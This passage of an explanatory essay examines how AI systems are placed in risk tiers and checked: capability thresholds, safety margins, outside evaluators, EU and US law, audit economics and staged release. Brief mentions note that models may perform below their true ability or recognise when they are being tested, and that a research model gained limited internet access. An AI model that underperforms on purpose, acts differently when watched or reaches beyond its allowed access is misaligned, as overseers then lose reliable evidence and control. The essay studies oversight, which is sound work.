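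A model can also become more capable after its test without further training. Suppose a model solves a hacking task one time in five, and its developer judges this too unreliable to matter. If someone later writes a program that lets the model try ten times and checks each attempt, the model has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A model may also perform below its true ability when tested, and the August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

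Both problems bias scores downwards, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Shrinking scores toward the average of comparable models wouldn't correct this, because those models' scores have the same bias.

### From capability to harm

A capability threshold places a model by what it can do, but impact depends on several later steps. For deliberate misuse, a rough version is

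expected harm = attempts × P(access) × P(safeguards fail) × added P(success) × severity

Suppose 100 people a year try to use each of two models to make a weapon. Model A would raise their chance of success by 10 percentage points, but its safeguards stop 99 per cent of these people. Model B would raise it by only 2 points, but anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. Model A would therefore add 0.1 successful attacks a year and model B would add 2. A capability threshold of 5 percentage points would put only model A in the higher tier, although model B would add 20 times as many successful attacks.

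In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company downgraded its February verdict as a result. The models' capabilities and tier hadn't changed. Most contractors presumably had no interest in weapons, so the harm was probably small. But during those months the risk estimate relied on a safeguard that wasn't working, and no capability test could have revealed this.

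Capability thresholds are still useful despite these examples, because staff can at least test what a model can do before its release, when nobody knows how many people will misuse it or how well its safeguards will hold. A developer that used only the final estimate of harm could also place a very dangerous model in the lowest tier by assuming excellent safeguards. It seems better to let capability determine how much review a model gets, and to have that review examine access and safeguards.

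### Safety margins

If tests have errors and models improve between tests, the alarm should go off before a model reaches the threshold. A simple rule is

alarm level = threshold − (rate of improvement × time between tests) − allowance for test error

Suppose the dangerous level is 100 on some scale, models gain 5 points a month, the company tests every four months, and test scores have a standard deviation of 15 around the truth. To be 95 per cent sure of flagging a model before it reaches the dangerous level, the company must allow about 25 points for test error and 20 for improvement between tests, so it should set the threshold at 55. If progress doubles, the company should lower the threshold to 35, or keep it at 55 and test every two months.

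Anthropic's 2023 policy included a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is a measure that counts better methods as if they were extra computation. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer. It also lengthened the testing interval for improvements made after training from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left too little time for thorough tests.

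Dropping the number doesn't remove the need for a margin, though the objection to false precision is fair. At the ninefold yearly growth in the policy's example, models would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months. At twice that rate they would use it up in five, and Anthropic now publishes its risk reports every three to six months. If the company had kept even a rough buffer, it would have seen the buffer shrink and known to test more often.

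Google DeepMind's framework uses "alert thresholds", which are test results that suggest a model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests. After its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, the company sped up its work on safeguards.

### Treating a model as over the line

A developer can also apply the higher tier's safeguards before it is sure a model belongs in that tier. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the biology threshold, and OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent that July.

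Whether a company should apply safeguards to a model that may have crossed a threshold depends on their cost and the harm they would prevent. If safeguards cost $20 million in staff time and lost customers, and would prevent $500 million of expected harm if the model is dangerous, the company should apply them whenever the chance of danger is above 4 per cent. A 40 per cent chance of having crossed a threshold is therefore more than enough. Most of the cost comes from building the safeguards, so applying them to the next model is cheaper. The people who lose out are mainly legitimate users, such as biologists whose ordinary questions are blocked by a classifier.

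A less obvious drawback is that the company then has little reason to find out whether the model was dangerous. It may reach the next threshold, where the safeguards are much more expensive, with poor evidence about how its tests relate to real harm.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

Outside evaluators can correct some of the bias in a developer's own judgement, but only if they see more than the developer's summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Still, reviewers who have only a report can check its reasoning but not whether it left something out.

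METR's eleven-week study went much further. Anthropic gave METR training data, staffing figures, scores for unreleased models and a model's forecast results. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline requests. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and where they mattered.

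The public therefore has to trust METR for much of the finding. This is clearly better than trusting Anthropic alone, since METR had less to gain from a low estimate and published a higher one than Anthropic did. A regulator with legal powers could go further and read the redacted evidence without publishing it.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a model or company over the research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The November declaration should therefore make such reviews compulsory for Anthropic's heavily redacted reports. Anthropic selects the reviewers with the trust's approval, and they can't have a financial interest in the company. Before the declaration, unless the trust stepped in, the policy required an outside review only if Anthropic itself decided that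 it was over the threshold, an arrangement similar to the one between Boeing and the FAA. Anthropic brought in METR anyway. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Reviews before internal use

Many frameworks put the main review just before public release, but a model can do harm earlier. Staff may use it for months to write code and run experiments, with fewer restrictions than customers have. OpenAI changed its process after a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, which led the company to pause its most advanced training for eleven days. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, it described separate reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to public release. It also introduced safety cases, which are written,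 evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage.

Several reviews give OpenAI more chances to correct a bad estimate, and each later review can use evidence from the one before. If each of two independent reviews misses a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time. The benefit is smaller if the same people rely on the same tests in both reviews. OpenAI's own staff also still make the decisions.

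### What the law requires

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models. Signatories have to define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that their model hasn't reached, and estimate when one of their models will reach it. They must leave a safety margin for testing errors and later improvements to the model. They also have to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed or they can't find anyone qualified. They send the AI Office the framework that defines these tiers and a report on each model.

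California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer. A large frontier developer has to publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, how it assesses them, which safeguards it applies as a result and how it uses outside evaluators. It doesn't have to hire any evaluators, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

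A developer that breaks its published framework can therefore face a fine, though not necessarily for every broken promise. Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in separate documents, so a breach of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* isn't automatically a breach of the law. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones. An authority could try to prove that progress had doubled, but it would struggle to prove that a model's help had become "significant". The European code addresses this problem by requiring measurable tiers, but developers can still choose the vaguer wording under California's law.

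## Checking classifications and revising them after release

The developer usually supplies much of the evidence used to place its system in a tier, so someone else has to check at least some of the placements. A regulator that can do only a few hundred checks a year has to choose which systems to check. After a system is released, the regulator gets better evidence than any forecast, because it can see how many people use the system and what goes wrong.

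### Checking the claims that save money

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor who puts money into a firm whose income only the firm can see. The investor can pay to verify the income, but doing so every time is wasteful. If payments depend on unverified income, though, the firm gains by underreporting it. The best fixed rule resembles ordinary debt. The firm pays a set amount, and the investor checks its books only if it reports that it can't pay. Insurance with a deductible works similarly, because the insurer investigates only when a customer files a claim.

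Reviewers should check the reports that benefit whoever makes them. Developers benefit from claiming a low tier, so most classification checks should go to low-tier claims. A developer that puts its hiring tool in tier 3 rarely has a reason to exaggerate, and an outside assessor will read its file anyway. Canada does the reverse, requiring peer review only for systems that its questionnaire places at Level II or above.

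Checking every low claim would be expensive where most systems are in low tiers. Townsend also showed that verifying at random can work better than a fixed rule. Suppose 1,000 systems have claimed an exemption and each check costs €5,000. A developer saves €300,000 by under-classifying and loses €1.5 million if an authority catches it. Under the earlier deterrence condition, randomly checking slightly more than one system in five would make under-classifying unprofitable. That costs about €1 million, compared with €5 million to check them all.

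In Townsend's model, verification always reveals the truth, and the investor always verifies when the contract requires it. An AI authority may find it hard to verify that consistently. If its checks deter cheating, they will mostly find correct classifications, and an authority short of staff will be tempted to stop checking.

### Errors that developers report themselves

A developer often learns that it has chosen the wrong tier before any authority does. It will keep quiet if owning up brings the full fine. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Kaplow and Shavell propose charging those who report themselves

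r = ps

where p is the chance that the authority would have caught them and s is the penalty for those it catches. With a 10 per cent chance of detection and a €1.5 million penalty, r is €150,000. A firm deciding whether to break the rule faces the same expected cost as before, so deterrence doesn't change. The authority saves money because it no longer has to investigate the firms that come forward, and those firms exchange a gamble for a certain payment.

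Suppose 120 of the 1,000 exempt systems belong in a higher tier, and the authority checks a tenth of the 1,000. On average, it finds 12 of the 120. If it charges self-reporters slightly less than €150,000, all 120 developers should in theory come forward. Checking a tenth of the remaining 880 systems then takes 88 checks, which is only 12 fewer. The main benefit is that 120 systems move to the right tier instead of 12. This matters more for classification than for a harmful act that is already over, because a wrong tier can still be corrected.

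A discount for self-reporting works only for developers that know they are in the wrong tier. It also has to be very large where detection is unlikely. At a 1 per cent chance of detection, r falls to €15,000. Firms that report themselves should still pay something, because otherwise a firm could under-classify, keep the savings and report itself when an inspection seemed close. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, authorities are to consider whether a firm notified them of its own infringement, but the article doesn't fix a discount, so a firm can't calculate in advance what it would pay if it reported itself.

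### What a random sample shows

Suppose 5,000 systems in a country have claimed an exemption. An authority picks 100 at random, has experts classify them again, and finds 12 in too low a tier. At a 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate is probably between 7 and 20 per cent, which would be 350 to 1,000 systems. A sample of 400 with the same share of errors would narrow the range to about 9 to 16 per cent. If the experts had found no errors among the 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

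Complaints can't provide such an estimate. If the authority receives 40 complaints and confirms 24 of them, it knows that 24 systems are in the wrong tier and almost nothing about the 4,960 that nobody complained about. If it receives 80 complaints the next year, under-classification may have doubled, or more people may have learned from a newspaper where to complain. Applicants who don't know that software ranked them won't complain, as New York's enforcement of its hiring law showed. A random sample also includes systems whose harms people don't notice.

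Experts who check a sample of classifications also make mistakes. If they find 12 apparent errors in 100 classifications but wrongly reject one correct classification in 20, about five of the 12 are their own mistakes, and the true error rate is nearer 7 per cent. A fall from 12 errors in 100 to six the next year could easily be chance, so year-to-year comparisons need larger samples. A sample drawn from a list of registered providers also misses those that never registered.

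European authorities could start by requesting a random 100 of the documents in which providers explain their exemptions. This would take little effort and, unlike a full evaluation, would not require a specific suspicion. It would at least show how many providers had written a plausible explanation.

A random sample is a poor way to find the worst cases. If five of the 5,000 systems do most of the harm, a sample of 100 has only about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

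### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A well-chosen check is of little use if the person who makes it wants to please the developer. The Indian state of Gujarat offers unusually good evidence of this because its pollution regulator let researchers change the rules for randomly chosen factories. Since 1996, many of the state's dirtier plants have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The safeguards were strict on paper. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

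*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes how Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues put about half of 473 plants under a new audit system for two years. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Other plants reported paying about 24,000, which was usually too little to cover the cost of taking the readings. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

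Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system reduced these false readings by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent of all readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' own research network, reports an average reduction of 28 per cent. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

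The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant can still bribe a well-paid auditor if no one repeats the readings, and repeated readings matter less to an auditor whose next job depends on a reputation for leniency. The new system also didn't reduce the number of missing audits. In a given year, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit under either system, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them.

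An AI classification is harder to recheck than a smokestack's emissions, because two honest lawyers may disagree about whether a search tool ranks people, while two laboratories measuring the same gas should get nearly the same number. An authority would have to allow for such disagreement before it cut anyone's pay. But the conflict of interest is the same wherever a developer picks its own assessor, as medical device manufacturers do in the EU.

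### Random checks and inspectors' own judgement

A second experiment in Gujarat tested whether more inspections, spread evenly, would reduce pollution. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, it covered 960 plants, of which 481 received extra visits from the state's own inspectors. Each was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year. The inspectors could not choose where the extra visits went.

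*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that inspections at these plants more than doubled, but the plants complied with the rules only slightly more often. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so finding many small violations changed little. When inspectors chose where to go, they visited half the plants less than once a year and went up to ten times to those they expected to be the dirtiest. In a model fitted to the experiment's data, visits that inspectors targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

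Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, but using it was far better than ignoring it. This is a strong argument against giving every system the same scrutiny.

The Gujarat inspectors, however, knew plants that had stood in the same place for years, an advantage a new AI authority lacks. English hospital inspectors also had plenty of data, but their risk scores did no better than chance. An authority can't know whether its own risk judgments are better than chance unless it also checks some systems at random for comparison.

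Suppose a reviewing body can check 300 systems a year, and it targets 200 and picks the other 100 at random. If it finds errors in 60 of the targeted systems and 12 of the random ones, its targeting works. It finds about 18 fewer errors than it would have by targeting all 300, but the random checks let it estimate the overall error rate. If the targeted checks also find errors in only 12 per cent of systems, its targeting is no better than random selection, and it should find another way to choose systems.

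### Who should classify

Checks matter less if someone other than the developer chooses the tier. Each alternative to classification by the developer has its own drawbacks and its own way of failing.

| Who classifies | Main cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Later checks by the authority | Chooses a tier that is too low |
| Regulator, on request | Officials' time and some delay | Doubtful cases never reach it |
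| Independent assessor | Fees and queues | Pleases the client who pays |
| Higher tier by default | Evidence from many harmless systems | Keeps small firms out or in too high a tier |

South Korea uses the second method as a supplement to the first. Under its AI Basic Act, a company must review for itself whether its system is "high-impact", and it can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. This helps an honest company with a borderline product, because it can show the confirmation to customers. But a company that suspects its system belongs in the higher tier can choose not to ask. Officials also work from the company's own description, so a company could get its product confirmed as low-impact by describing it narrowly. If 2,000 companies asked each year and each request took an official five days, the ministry would need about 45 full-time officials. Publishing the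 answers would reduce that number, because companies with similar products could rely on earlier decisions.

An independent assessor can examine the system as well as its description. The Gujarat results suggest that the authority should assign the assessor and pay from a common fund, which it could finance with a flat fee on developers. This would remove much of the pressure on assessors to please clients, but it would not create more assessors. If a law requires more assessors than exist, systems will queue for review, as medical devices have queued for certificates in Europe.

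Under a default-high rule, a system belongs in the higher tier until its developer proves that it belongs in a lower one. For example, a medical device with no predecessor starts in class III in the United States. This rule makes missing evidence count against the developer, who can collect more. If missing evidence instead leads to a lower tier, as with unknown answers on Canada's questionnaire, developers have an incentive not to collect it.

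When rules classify systems as high-risk by default, the total cost of proving systems harmless depends on how many in the category are. Suppose each proof costs €40,000 and a category has 1,000 systems. Proving every harmless system harmless would cost €36 million if there are 900 of them, but €8 million if there are 200. Faced with that expense, some small firms will give up instead. Default-high rules therefore suit narrow categories in which most systems are dangerous. They also need someone other than the developer to judge the proof, which the AI Act's Article 6(3) filter doesn't provide.

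### Counting users after release

Once a product is in use, an authority can replace some forecasts with actual counts, such as the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, has a top tier for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to *Digital Services Act* (2026), a summary by the law professor Steve Peers, these services must assess and reduce the risks they create, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and pay a yearly fee for their supervision. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

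The companies count their own users and publish the totals, and the European Commission then decides whether to designate a service. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT, which had declared 159.1 million users, Reddit, with 57.2 million, and Roblox, with 46.6 million (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). They have until the end of December to comply (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers*). Roblox's total is less than 4 per cent above the threshold for designation, and counting people who use both a phone and a laptop twice instead of once could easily change a total by more than that.

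An undisputed user count doesn't settle a product's classification if people disagree about what kind of product it is. OpenAI declared 120.4 million users for ChatGPT's search function in October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. But as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains, it was unclear whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is legally a search engine. The Commission had hoped to decide by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026). The decision took five months longer, and during that time ChatGPT stayed in the lower tier despite being far over the user threshold. The higher tier's duties will apply 14 months after OpenAI published the first figure.

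The main dispute over counting concerns Zalando, a German online fashion shop that sells its own stock and hosts other sellers. Only the hosting makes it an online platform under the law, so only people who saw the other sellers' information should count. Zalando estimated this number at about 30 million, based on the other sellers' share of its sales. The Commission counted all 83 million of the site's users. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission. According to the court's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), the Commission could treat all visitors as having seen the other sellers' information because Zalando could not tell which of them had.

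The ruling works like a default-high rule for missing data. It seems fair in this case, because sales are a poor measure of how many people saw a product. Many visitors look at a dress without buying it, and Zalando showed the same product page whoever the seller was. The decision also gives platforms a reason to keep better records. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the law applies unevenly without a common counting method, which is a reasonable complaint when crossing the threshold brings costly duties. Peers reports that Zalando's appeal, and Amazon's against a similar ruling, were still pending as of October 2026.

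A service can also leave the top tier. The Commission dropped the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, after its user numbers had stayed below the threshold of 45 million for a year. The waiting period stops a service near the threshold from changing tiers every few months. Stripchat's owner still continued its court challenge, which the General Court rejected on 14 October 2026. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) lists the judgment as covering legal certainty and equal treatment.

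User counts are a better guide to ordinary harms than to rare disasters, but they don't measure how often a system makes errors or how much harm each error does. A tool that 40 judges use to set prison sentences can do serious harm, though it will never have 45 million users. Counts also go out of date quickly. A product whose use doubles every three months grows sixteenfold between yearly reports. A developer may be unable to count users at all if customers run the model on their own computers.

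### Incidents and changed use

Incident reports contain some of the information that user counts lack. For frequent harms, an authority can reopen a classification once reports reach a set number. Suppose a third of serious harms are reported, and a developer puts its tool in tier 1, claiming that it seriously harms nine people a year. If the claim is accurate, the authority should receive about three reports a year. If it reopens the file at seven reports in a year, an accurate developer has only about a 3 per cent chance each year of an unnecessary review. If the tool actually harms 50 people a year, the authority receives about 17 reports a year and reaches seven in roughly five months.

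An authority should reopen a system's file immediately after a single severe accident, but a year without one is little reason to relax its scrutiny. Suppose 5 per cent of the systems in the bottom tier belong higher, and that each of these has a 10 per cent chance a year of a severe accident, compared with 0.1 per cent for the rest. After one accident, the probability that the system is in the wrong tier rises from 5 per cent to 84 per cent. A year without an accident lowers it only to 4.5 per cent.

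If reporting an incident can move a system up a tier, developers have a reason not to report it. The penalty for hiding an incident therefore has to be greater than the burden of moving up. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but not providers that have classified their systems as exempt. Unless customers and affected people can report incidents too, authorities will hear least about these exempt systems, whose classifications most need checking.

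A change in how a system is used can trigger reclassification before anyone is hurt. In its estimate, the hiring company assumed 50,000 applications a year, with recruiters making the final choice. An authority could record both assumptions in the file and require a new classification if the volume rises by half or if customers switch on automatic rejection. The tool's logs would also show whether recruiters still make decisions. If they overrule only one ranking in 5,000, the human check is mostly a formality. A similar limit on stabilizer movement in the 737 MAX would have required Boeing to review the hazard rating when it roughly quadrupled that movement.

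Such limits need some slack. If every small update or new customer reopened the file, authorities would have more files than they could read.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can release a system to a small group first to collect evidence from real use without exposing everyone at once. This takes some time and causes some harm, but the developer and the authority learn which tier the system belongs in.

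Suppose a government handles 50,000 benefit claims a year and its officials wrongly refuse 150 people. A new AI tool would wrongly refuse 50 if it works as promised, but 1,000 if it has a hidden fault. The chance of a fault is one in five. The table shows the change in wrongful refusals over the first year.

| Decision | No fault | Fault | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere and don't look again | 100 fewer | 850 more | 90 more |
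| Use it everywhere, withdraw it after three months if faulty | 100 fewer | 213 more | 38 fewer |
| Use it for a tenth of claims for three months, then expand or stop | 78 fewer | 21 more | 58 fewer |

The small trial covers 1,250 claims. A sound tool would wrongly refuse one or two people and a faulty one about 25, a difference that is easy to detect only if someone rechecks the refusals. The government should also decide before the trial how many wrongful refusals would stop the release. Otherwise, people who want to expand the release can explain away a bad result.

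If a fault were less likely, full release with a quick withdrawal could be better, because the trial would mostly delay the benefits of a good tool. With a 5 per cent chance of a fault, full release would prevent about 84 wrongful refusals in the first year, compared with about 73 for the staged release.

Staged release is much less useful when the harm is rare and sudden. If nothing goes wrong in 1,250 uses, the rate of disaster is probably below about one in 400, but that is still too high if a single disaster could kill thousands. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 uses without a disaster. Attackers may also stay away during a trial, or not be among the selected users.

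Other harms appear only at scale. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's tool can apply elsewhere, but if every employer in a city uses the same tool, they may all reject that person. A trial at one company would not reveal this.

A developer also has to be able to stop a release. It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't retrieve one that people have downloaded. OpenAI tried a partial solution in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. It could not take back any of them, but it could watch how people used a weaker version before it published a stronger one. A developer can also offer a model through its own servers for some months before it publishes the files. Publishing them is still irreversible, and moving the model to a higher tier afterwards won't affect the copies that people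 already have, so the review before publication has to be deep enough for every later use.
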